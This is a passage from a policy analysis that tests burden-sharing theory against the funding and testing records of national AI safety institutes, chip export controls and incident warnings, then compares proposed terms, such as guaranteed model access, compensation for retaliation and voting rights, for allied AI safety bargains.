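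Incident response includes both warning other countries and repairing servers. A single good warning can serve every country, so warning is a best-shot good. Repair is a weakest-link good to the extent that an agent can use one country's unprotected server to attack others. A government gets most of the benefit of repairing its own servers, but its warnings mainly help others. Suppose a warning would benefit each of nineteen other governments by 1 unit and harm the sender by 3 units through embarrassment. Sending it would produce a net gain of 16 units, but the sender would bear all of the harm and probably keep quiet.

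The theory therefore predicts that, in incidents affecting more than one country, the time from discovering a vulnerability to first warning another country will usually be longer than the time from receiving the warning to fixing the vulnerability. Investigators could check this against the dates of past incidents. Sharing warnings only with governments that send them should shorten the delay in sending warnings, since it makes them a club good, a benefit that can be withheld from those who don't contribute.

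The prediction holds only if the country that receives a warning can act on it. A government without skilled staff could take longer to repair its systems than the sender took to give the warning, and richer states would then have an interest in paying for the repairs. The embarrassment of reporting an incident must also be a larger risk than hiding it. If governments expect the incident to become public anyway, hiding it may harm them more than reporting it, and warnings should arrive sooner.

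## Where does burden-sharing theory fit the record, and where does it fail?

The United States has by far the largest economy in the Network and, on the figures available, spends the smallest share of it on a testing institute. Olson and Zeckhauser's model of alliances predicts the opposite. The theory fits other parts of the record better, such as how few governments test models before release, but it needs amending to explain which governments do the testing.

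### What the institutes cost

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to be the best-funded body of its kind. It gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. Mint's *AI oversight* also mentions £240 million that the institute got in 2025, but this isn't extra money, because the UK government listed that sum as AISI's allocation for a whole Spending Review period. The science ministry's annual report, DSIT (2026), gives the research settlement's years as 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the average is £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives no period. If spread over the same four years, this would raise the average to £90 million a year.

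The UK AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts the staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical. Press reports of roughly 100 employees probably counted only the technical staff.

The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the previous two years. A government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

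Japan's budget has changed most. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, lists 31 staff, some of whom also hold other posts, and ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion. At the exchange rate in the same document, that is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the UK AISI's annual budget.

Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Australia has committed A$29.9 million, according to the personal blog hey.paris. The four-year spending period for Australia in the table is an assumption.

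| Government | Money for the institute | Year | Staff | Yearly sum per million of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | 2026 | about 200 | £22 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Japan, before expansion | ¥380 million | fiscal 2024 | 31 | ¥0.58 | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| Japan, with new money | ¥8.8 billion, one-off | fiscal 2025 | 60 planned | ¥14 | Japan's Cabinet Office |
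| Canada | C$50 million over five years | from 2024 | – | C$3.1 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | announced 2025 | – | A$2.7 | hey.paris |
| United States | $10 million a year | fiscal 2026 | about 30 in 2024 | $0.33 | FedScoop; Japan's Cabinet Office for staff |

The GDP figures behind the table are rounded estimates for 2025: £3 trillion for Britain, ¥650 trillion for Japan, C$3.2 trillion for Canada, A$2.8 trillion for Australia and $30.6 trillion for the United States. The table omits the other five members because their spending on testing is hard to separate from other work. France's institute coordinates existing bodies, South Korea's is part of a state research institute, and the EU's AI Office also enforces a law. Singapore gave the job to a university centre it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million for research on digital trust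 in general.

Among these five countries, larger economies do not spend a larger share. The rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent is −0.6 with Japan's old budget and −0.1 with its new one, while the theory predicts a positive number. But five cases can show very little, because a positive correlation would have to reach 0.9 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Even with all ten members, it would have to reach about 0.56. Dropping the United States and using Japan's new budget raises the correlation to 0.8.

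Institute budgets also leave out some of what governments contribute. American nuclear laboratories have tested models, and Japan's institute has given other countries data sets made by a separate national research institute, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. But these omissions are too small to explain the American gap. CAISSI would need about $670 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of GDP. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give it $20 million, told a hearing that it would eventually need closer to $100 million, FedScoop reports. Even that would only bring American spending roughly level with Canada's as a share of GDP.

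The best-shot version of the theory, in which only the largest effort counts, does allow a smaller state to do the work. In the earlier example, the large state valued safety at 100. It would gain 100 ln(100/s) by replacing a small state's effort of s with its own, at a cost of 100. Once s is above about 37, the gain is smaller than the cost, so the large state does better to rely on the small one. Britain's economy is about 13 per cent the size of America's, so to reach that level Britain would have to value testing nearly three times as highly for its size as America does. That is possible, but an arrangement in which the United States paid for everything would be just as stable, so the theory can't predict which of the two will pay.

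### The three predictions

The theory predicted that one or two institutes would do most of the testing before release, and the record fits this well. DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, while Japan's Cabinet Office admits that its institute has lacked the people and money to evaluate models and has mainly written guides for companies. The work is unequally divided even between Britain and the United States. According to Transformer, the developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre.

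Japan may soon provide a harder test of the theory. It plans to have 60 staff within a year and 100 within three, and wants to examine frontier models before release. If it pays to repeat British tests whose results it could get for free, that will count against the theory. Its first projects, which concentrate on Japanese-language output and on robots that work alongside people, suggest it won't repeat them.

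Burden-sharing theory predicted that the most permissive supplier would set the level of export controls and would tighten only if Washington paid or threatened it. This fits the continued Dutch and Japanese servicing of machines in Chinese factories while Congress prepares the MATCH Act. But the theory doesn't explain why the United States, which was expected to want strict controls more than anyone else, loosened its own controls on the H200 chip.

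The third prediction, that governments would be slower to warn another country than to repair their own systems, has one case for it and one against. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, and Australia took the portal offline five days later, although this warning came from a company rather than a government. The case against is Japan, which had made little progress a year after American officials warned it about hackers in its defence networks. The theory allows for a country that can't act on a warning, but Japan was also reluctant to accept foreign help.

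### When the leader turns help away

The standard burden-sharing model assumes that a government may contribute too little, but that nobody stops it from contributing more. AISI had the staff and money to test new models in September, but the US government asked the developers not to give AISI access until American agencies had finished.

The best reply comes from Buchanan's theory of clubs. A club limits its membership because each new member, besides paying a share of the cost, adds to the crowding. Here, a second government with early access to a model adds another place the model could leak from, and American agencies may want time to fix their own systems first. But clubs normally admit those who pay, and Britain pays more than the United States, so only crowding can explain the refusal.

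If Washington restricts access because of the risk of leaks, we would expect it to withhold the most from partners with poor security, especially when a model is dangerous. Britain is an odd partner to exclude on those grounds. It belongs to the Five Eyes, and AISI's last interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but not Mythos 5.1, which came out in the same month. AISI regained access after lobbying, with no reported change in its security. So the club model can describe what happened but would not have predicted it.

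### Costs that budgets leave out

The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, about a hundred times AISI's yearly budget. Comparing budgets therefore leaves out what may be the largest contributions. It can also make fear of retaliation look like free riding, since a government may do nothing because it expects China to retaliate rather than because it expects others to do the work.

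A defender of the theory can answer that burdens don't have to be financial. In *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), the political scientist James Morrow argued that an alliance between a strong state and a weak one is often a trade in which the strong state provides security and the weak one gives up some freedom of action, for example by letting its ally use military bases. On this view, Japan's export rules are partly a contribution in return for American protection, even though they appear in no budget.

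The amended theory predicts that the partners most exposed to China will do least. South Korea fits, since its companies own large factories in China and it has imposed fewer controls of its own than Japan or the Netherlands. But outsiders rarely know what retaliation a government expects. If they infer it from a refusal, the theory can explain any refusal, but only after it happens. Testing the theory would require estimating each country's exposure before it received a request.

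### Small states that nobody can replace

In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, a small ally can hold back because its own effort hardly affects the total. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Netherlands, because if the Dutch government freely licensed exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, its allies could not make up for it by doing more.

Bargaining theory deals with this better than with any of the other problems. In the earlier weakest-link example, where the smallest contribution sets the level, the small state lost about 18 by raising its contribution and the large state gained about 70. Any payment from the large state between those figures leaves both better off. If they split the joint gain of 52 equally, the payment is about 44, far more than the small state's loss.

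Threats by the large state lower the payment. Suppose it can make the small state lose 20 for refusing, without losing anything itself. An equal split of the gain then gives the small state a payment of only about 34. A threatened loss of about 88 would reduce the payment to zero.

There is no public record of Washington paying the Netherlands for its export controls. The Dutch did get to license ASML's older machines themselves, and Washington exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from its wider rule on foreign products. But both countries already had controls of their own, so this is only weak evidence of Dutch bargaining power. Washington can also make serious threats, because ASML needs American components.

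The amended theory predicts that Dutch terms will get worse as Washington's threats become more credible or as another country learns to make comparable machines. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and the Dutch then get more say over the rules, bargaining theory will have failed in one of its best cases.

### Different goods and private owners

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the institutes into three groups. Britain and the United States build testing skills inside government to keep a technical lead. The EU, with France as the example, concentrates on the AI Act and rules for the market. Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source tools and their research communities to help put AI into practice. Japan wants to take the best from all three. If these governments are pursuing different goals, it is misleading to say that a small contributor is free riding on a large one.

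The joint product model, in which spending brings a national benefit as well as a shared one, can explain much of this. It predicts that governments will pay for the tests that are most useful at home. Canada has contributed to joint tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Japan is paying for tests in Japanese.

The model also predicts that governments will neglect research whose benefits everyone shares. Published alignment research is close to a pure public good. But AISI's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams around the world, according to the institute's advertisement, and Canada has a C$1 million partnership with AISI to fund the same kind of research. The sums are small, but the joint product model does not obviously explain why AISI is paying foreign researchers for results that anyone can use.

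Private ownership creates a different problem for the theory. NATO's members decide how to use their own tanks, but companies own the frontier models, do much of the testing, and decide which outsiders get access, as long as Washington allows it. One way to repair the theory is to treat developers as running the club. They benefit when a skilled, publicly funded institute finds their mistakes before customers do, so they should welcome the best one or two testers but have little reason to admit a fourth or fifth.

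Japan's experience so far is consistent with this. Its institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. The Cabinet Office says the two agreed to share evaluation methods, develop tools and exchange views on future technology, but does not mention early access to models. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which also makes sense for a company that would get the testing free. But this version of the theory predicts what companies will do. It is much less useful for predicting what governments will do, because a government that doubles its institute's budget may still get no access.

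### Protection, status and industry

Some partners may contribute because they depend on American protection. One could distinguish this motive from free riding by watching what they do when Washington does less. A free rider would have to do more itself, while a government that contributed mainly to please Washington could contribute less.

American funding has been flat for three years, and in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Britain promised AISI more money that October, and Japan had decided on its own expansion the previous winter. Both seem to be responding to the fact that they can no longer count on American work, more than to a request from an ally. But Britain may also have been reacting to incidents. Its promise followed a summer of them and came two days after governments and companies shut down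 websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, The Straits Times reports.

Status is a better explanation for some of the British spending. In its advertisement for a director, AISI talks of turning its technical ability into "lasting international influence", and Burnham wants Britain to be "honest brokers" between other countries on AI, according to Business Standard. When another country's institute grows, a free rider would do less, while a government that wants status would try to catch up, so a government's response would help distinguish the two motives.

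Japan is trying to catch up. In December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told her ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, the size of Britain's, and to host an AI summit as soon as possible. Neither target is based on an estimate of how much testing Japan needs. But she also mentioned growing anxiety about AI's safety, and a government starting late might reasonably copy the most successful institute.

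Governments may also want an industry that tests and certifies AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British companies and research groups doing this work provide 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The British government calculates that, with the right support, the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. In an article carried by QOSHE, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), an Australian member of parliament proposes spending up to A$100 million a year on the country's institute so that it can lead the new industry. That would be about A$36 per A$1 million of GDP, a larger share than Britain's.

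AISI's Inspect software is free, but Japan's institute hired NEC and other companies to develop a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output, and published it under its own name. A free rider wouldn't pay for something that another government gives away, but a government building an industry might pay its own companies to make it. Alternatively, Japan may have needed a tool that worked better in Japanese. If other governments commission similar tools for languages that Inspect already handles well, industrial interest will be the more likely reason.

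## What terms would make partners more likely to accept?

Britain pays for testing partly because it wants influence and a new industry. A government asked to give up exports, or to admit that a foreign AI agent got into its servers, has less to gain. Several writers have therefore proposed bargains in which partners accept specific duties and get chips, money or access to models in return. Governments have tried many of these terms in agreements on missile sales, oil sharing and fighter aircraft, but only a few in AI.

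### Bargains led by Washington

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, share AI's benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous models and the chips to build them away from non-members. The benefits would partly compensate countries for taking on the other two duties. They could include subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, or cash, and the receiving governments would lead in saying what they wanted.

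Members would negotiate common standards and write them into national law. Experts from a central body would check compliance, and members would also assess one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A government that broke the rules could lose its membership and its supply of frontier chips and models. O'Keefe noted that a government might take the benefits and then defect. It would still have any chips or model weights already shared with it.

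The proposal also assumed that the United States, which would lead the agreement, would regulate its own developers. Washington has since chosen a voluntary accord with them, so it would not currently meet the agreement's first commitment.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, made access to chips the main reward for joining. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be regulating frontier AI properly. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the scheme by themselves because they control the supply chain. They would begin with a registry that gave each chip an identity number, then add audits and hardware security features, and only later refuse chips to countries outside the scheme. Chips go out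 of date within a few years, so a government could not stock up and then leave.

Belfield acknowledged that this would divide countries into haves and have-nots, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. A bigger problem is that suppliers sometimes want to sell to outsiders. In 2008 the governments that supply nuclear technology exempted India from their main restriction, although India had never joined the treaty. Washington's approval of H200 sales to China raises the same doubt about restrictions on chips. A country has little reason to accept inspections if a rival can buy the chips without being inspected.

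Belfield's other proposal gives allies a share in building the models. The US government, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for a computing cluster that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Taiwan and the Netherlands could contribute their part of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada their researchers, and France and Scandinavia cheap electricity. Members would get access to the resulting models, either remotely or through licensed local organisations that held the weights. Belfield expected the US government to make the final decisions after consulting the other members, who could object or withdraw. He ranked this project above a private or purely American one on legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, but last on feasibility.

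The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the United States should become the world's default supplier of AI, winning over customers, developers and allies before China can make a credible offer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) likewise argues that democracies have a short period in which they can pull ahead in computing infrastructure. Both proposals could give partners a reason to stay close to Washington. But buying American AI is not a safety role, so an agreement would still need to include a duty to test models or report incidents.

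### Acting without Washington

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that middle powers sign a binding agreement to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability, without waiting for the United States or China to cooperate. Middle powers are countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but no realistic chance of matching American or Chinese AI alone. The alternative, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that it still respects their sovereignty once AI has given it overwhelming strength.

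Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the plan is honest about what stopping the United States would take, and that this makes it impossible to sell. He says middle powers would have to threaten a former ally with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. Any one of them would gain a great deal by making a separate deal with Washington.

Leicht also objects to milder attempts to steer American developers from abroad. If a European rule becomes too burdensome, a company can ask the US government to threaten retaliation. He argues that such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that. Voters in a middle power will also ask why their government is using scarce bargaining power on a global cause. Leicht would instead have these governments protect their own citizens from AI-enabled crime and attacks,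 which would benefit other countries too.

Leicht, who co-wrote the Foundation for American Innovation report, wants middle powers to bargain for long-term agreements with American developers that would secure frontier AI for their ministries and companies. These agreements would be tied to data centres and backed by governments. He says they should cover the risks that a supplier raises its prices, diverts scarce computing power to other customers, or cuts a country off. Being able to switch suppliers helps with the first two risks. In case of a cutoff, he suggests secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work and a less capable model from a close ally as a fallback.

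He thought a complete cutoff was unlikely because it would destroy the exporter's credibility. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 makes a cutoff seem more likely, which supports his case for a fallback but weakens his case for relying on contracts.

Brookings, which supports a coalition, wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to build enough shared capacity in industrial AI to keep a choice of suppliers. It doesn't propose dictating American policy, and it warns against using Europe's lithography machines or South Korea's memory chips as leverage. Public purchasing would provide much of the money. European public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, whereas the EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion for new AI data centres.

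Members of this coalition would receive rights to shared computers and intellectual property in return for their contributions, and would lose subsidised access if they stopped contributing. A supermajority would approve large spending decisions, so no single government could block them. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, as long as they did not hand over shared assets. Brookings expects Washington to respond with threats over chip licences, cloud services, tariffs or security ties, and advises the coalition to build up stocks and alternative suppliers beforehand.

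Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) goes further, arguing that a partnership of such countries could build frontier models itself and must do so to protect its sovereignty. Leicht thinks this would waste money, and that politicians who had paid for a failing project would be slow to admit it was failing. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has sided with the coalition-builders, urging like-minded countries to develop and govern AI together. The research group Forethought takes a position in between, arguing that middle powers should help the United States against China and use its need for their help as leverage.

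The disagreement depends partly on how powerful AI will make its owners. If American companies remain ordinary exporters that want foreign customers, a contract for access could serve a partner well for years. If one country gains overwhelming military and economic strength, it will care much less about its reputation with customers, and the warning about the Vassal's Wager becomes more serious. But a coalition that acted early to prevent that would have to confront the United States while still depending on it for chips and, in many cases, defence.

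### Five terms compared

| Term | Tried | Only proposed for AI | Partners it would probably move | Main cost to the leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Missile sales to Britain from 1963 | A binding right to test or use new models | Britain, the Emirates | Leaks, and less time to fix its own systems first |
| Money or computing power | Aid tied to export controls in 1951; chips for the Gulf in 2025 | Benefit-sharing in return for safety rules | Kenya, Kazakhstan, the Emirates | Subsidies, and the risk that chips reach an adversary |
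| Compensation for retaliation | Oil sharing from 1974; aid during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 | A fund for partners that China punishes over AI | South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Possibly billions, but only if retaliation comes |
| A vote on decisions | CoCom; the International Monetary Fund | Votes on AI controls or shared computers | The Netherlands, Germany, India | Delay, and sometimes defeat |
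| The right to leave | The F-35 programme; the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Exit from a joint AI project | India, Singapore, Kazakhstan | Lost contributions, and assets that leave with the partner |

The fourth column is a judgement from what these governments have said and done, since nobody has offered them the full set of terms.

### Guaranteed access

The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* reports that the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said they would "work seamlessly". The agreement did not stop the White House from asking developers in September 2026 to keep new models from Britain. It was a memorandum between two institutes, which gave Britain a weak basis for a claim against the White House.

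Britain has had more durable access to American missiles. In 1960 President Eisenhower promised to sell it the Skybolt missile, and Britain agreed at about the same time to host American submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland. Washington cancelled Skybolt two years later because of its cost and failed tests, but the submarines stayed. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan obtained Polaris missiles instead, under a formal agreement of 1963 in which Britain paid an extra 5 per cent towards their development. The two governments later extended the agreement to Trident missiles, and it is still in force.

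A formal agreement and physical possession of the missiles probably both helped Britain accept its reliance on the United States. Britain carries the missiles on its own submarines, so if the United States changed its mind, the effect would not be immediate. A tester who uses a model through a developer's connection, however, can lose access in minutes. Keeping a copy of the weights on an isolated machine in Britain would make access harder to withdraw, but it would also create another place where someone could steal the model.

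Washington could make a smaller concession by keeping its first look at each model but promising that British testers would wait no longer than a fixed number of days. That would meet Washington's stated wish to secure American systems first and let Britain plan its work. For the Emirates, which are more interested in using AI than in testing it, the equivalent would be for Washington to publish the conditions under which chip deliveries would continue.

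### Money and computing power

The United States has made aid conditional on export controls before. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that knowingly let listed strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc was to lose American aid. Much of Western Europe then needed that aid, which gave it a reason to cooperate. But the president could make exceptions for most goods, and presidents did so because the United States needed its European allies too much to cut them off.

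Chips have a similar use today. The Emirates accepted security conditions to get them, which is the best evidence that computing power can persuade a partner to accept terms. Washington gives up unusually little when the buyer pays full price, and the main risk is that chips or computing time will end up with a Chinese company. Poorer countries would need subsidies as well. Kenya already tests models and is drafting demanding rules, so paying for its computers and staff would extend work it has chosen to do.

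Washington has begun to offer more help to buyers of American AI. The Atlantic Council reports that the American AI Export Program, which the White House presented in New Delhi in February 2026, includes financing through the World Bank and American lending agencies. A new branch of the Peace Corps would help countries use AI in public services, and partners' leading AI companies could join American projects. The programme is announced policy rather than a proposal, but its purpose is to sell American technology. Tying cheaper finance to incident reporting would bring it closer to O'Keefe's bargain. Some buyers would turn to free Chinese models instead, so the reporting duty would have to be light or the discount on finance large.

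Leicht considers the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States close to what a partner should want, but says it has stalled.

### Compensation for retaliation

Oil-importing countries designed the most relevant precedent after Arab producers embargoed the Netherlands and the United States in 1973 for supporting Israel. Under the 1974 agreement that set up the International Energy Agency, a member that loses more than 7 per cent of its normal oil supply can draw on the other members' supplies, but it must absorb the first 7 per cent itself by cutting consumption. All members must hold reserves. Once officials find that the threshold has been reached, sharing goes ahead unless a large majority of members votes to stop it.

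In the agency's first fifty years no member triggered this sharing, though members released oil from their reserves together five times, so it is hard to know whether they would have honoured the promise. The design still suits AI well, and a similar agreement could cover gallium, germanium or rare-earth magnets. A member whose supply was cut would bear the loss alone up to a set level, and the others would automatically help beyond it. A partner deciding whether to restrict sales to China would then know roughly how much it could lose. Minerals are easier to share than tourists or car sales, so members would have to compensate each other with money for those other losses.

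Governments have also compensated partners in cash. After the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, Jordan, Turkey and Egypt lost trade, oil and workers' earnings. The United States organised a group of donors that promised them more than $10 billion, most of it from Gulf states, Japan and European countries. The payments covered the cost of enforcing sanctions and the wider damage from the crisis. They show that the leading state can arrange compensation without paying most of it.

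Companies can lose money from chip controls through the sales they give up and through China's response. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes using public research money to compensate companies for the lost sales and so win over allies. If ASML lost the full $9 billion of sales at risk under the MATCH Act and would have kept about a third of it as operating profit, covering the lost profit would cost about $3 billion.

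The United States would have its own reason to pay for part of its partners' losses. In a RAND study, *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) considers the controls on ASML necessary but points out that the company's lost revenue would otherwise help fund research on which American AI hardware depends. Compensation for Chinese retaliation is harder to price, and a government that expected full compensation might provoke Beijing carelessly. Requiring the affected country to bear the first part of the loss, as the oil agreement does, would reduce that risk.

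### A vote on decisions

CoCom gave every member a veto over exceptions, and the United States accepted this for four decades. It also accepts weighted voting in the International Monetary Fund, where it holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes. The most important decisions there need 85 per cent, so the United States can block them but can't pass them alone. It has therefore agreed to share decisions when it could be sure of stopping the ones it disliked most.

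For AI controls, partners could vote on which machines belong on a common list and what evidence is needed to add one. This would matter to the Netherlands, which objects to the MATCH Act partly because Washington would decide for it. It might also matter to India, since an Indian government could more easily defend a rule it had helped write. Voting would slow Washington down, and a partner with large sales to China could use its vote to protect them. Excluding partners from votes on their own exports would reduce that risk, but the Dutch would be very unlikely to accept this for ASML.

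A vote would help less with a new AI model, because testers may have only a few weeks before its release. Belfield's version, in which Washington consults its allies and then decides, is more realistic in that case. He notes that allies who could withdraw their money and researchers would still have some influence.

### The right to leave

Belfield uses the F-35 fighter programme as his model. Partner governments paid towards development at three levels, and those that paid more got more say and better terms. Canada joined the development phase in 2002 but ordered no aircraft until 2023. During those two decades, its companies won contracts, and its government could change its mind about the aircraft without leaving the programme.

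Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme hurt both sides. Turkey had paid more than $1 billion and planned to buy about 100 aircraft, but the United States removed it in 2019 after it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system, which Washington feared could collect information on the F-35. Turkey lost its aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million on moving the production of Turkish-made parts. The programme could survive the expulsion because Turkey had not yet taken any F-35s home.

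A country's withdrawal from an arrangement is more dangerous if it keeps what it received. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to require a right to take back nuclear material and equipment from any country that left the treaty. Suppliers could set the same condition for chips, but returning a model's weights would not show that the country had kept no copy.

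Washington therefore has to choose between giving a partner access it can rely on and ensuring that the partner can't take the model if it leaves. If the partner only has a connection to the model, Washington can cut it off. Holding the weights would protect the partner from that, but it could then keep the model after leaving. Britain's record of protecting American secrets might justify giving it a copy for testing, while Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Chinese-led AI organisation, would more probably get a connection.

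For nonaligned governments, the freedom to keep other partners may matter more than a formal exit clause. The draft State Department letter about conflicting memberships is at odds with that freedom. Washington could instead restrict what Kazakhstan shares with Beijing about a particular project, without limiting its memberships. The United States would give up some exclusivity but gain a rule whose compliance inspectors could check.

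### Promises that partners can believe

Partners will value each of these terms less if they expect the US government to reverse its policy, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo than a regulation, but also harder to adopt.

Governments can reduce the risk that a partner stops keeping its commitments by exchanging benefits in stages. For example, Malaysia could require data centres to identify their customers for a year while the United States eases chip licences for the same period, and both governments could renew these measures after an inspection. Neither would lose much if the other stopped. The San Francisco working groups could try this without a new treaty. Richer members could also pay compensation into a fund before asking South Korea or Japan to restrict sales, so that these countries would not depend on a future Congress to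 approve the money.

Incident reports are harder to exchange in stages, because a government can't take back a warning that has exposed its own weak servers, so the protections have to come first. Partners could agree that nobody will publish a report or use it to impose penalties for a fixed period, and that the sender will get technical help. Australia's experience suggests that some of these protections would fail under pressure from parliament and the press, but a government would at least know that its partners had promised not to make the embarrassment worse.
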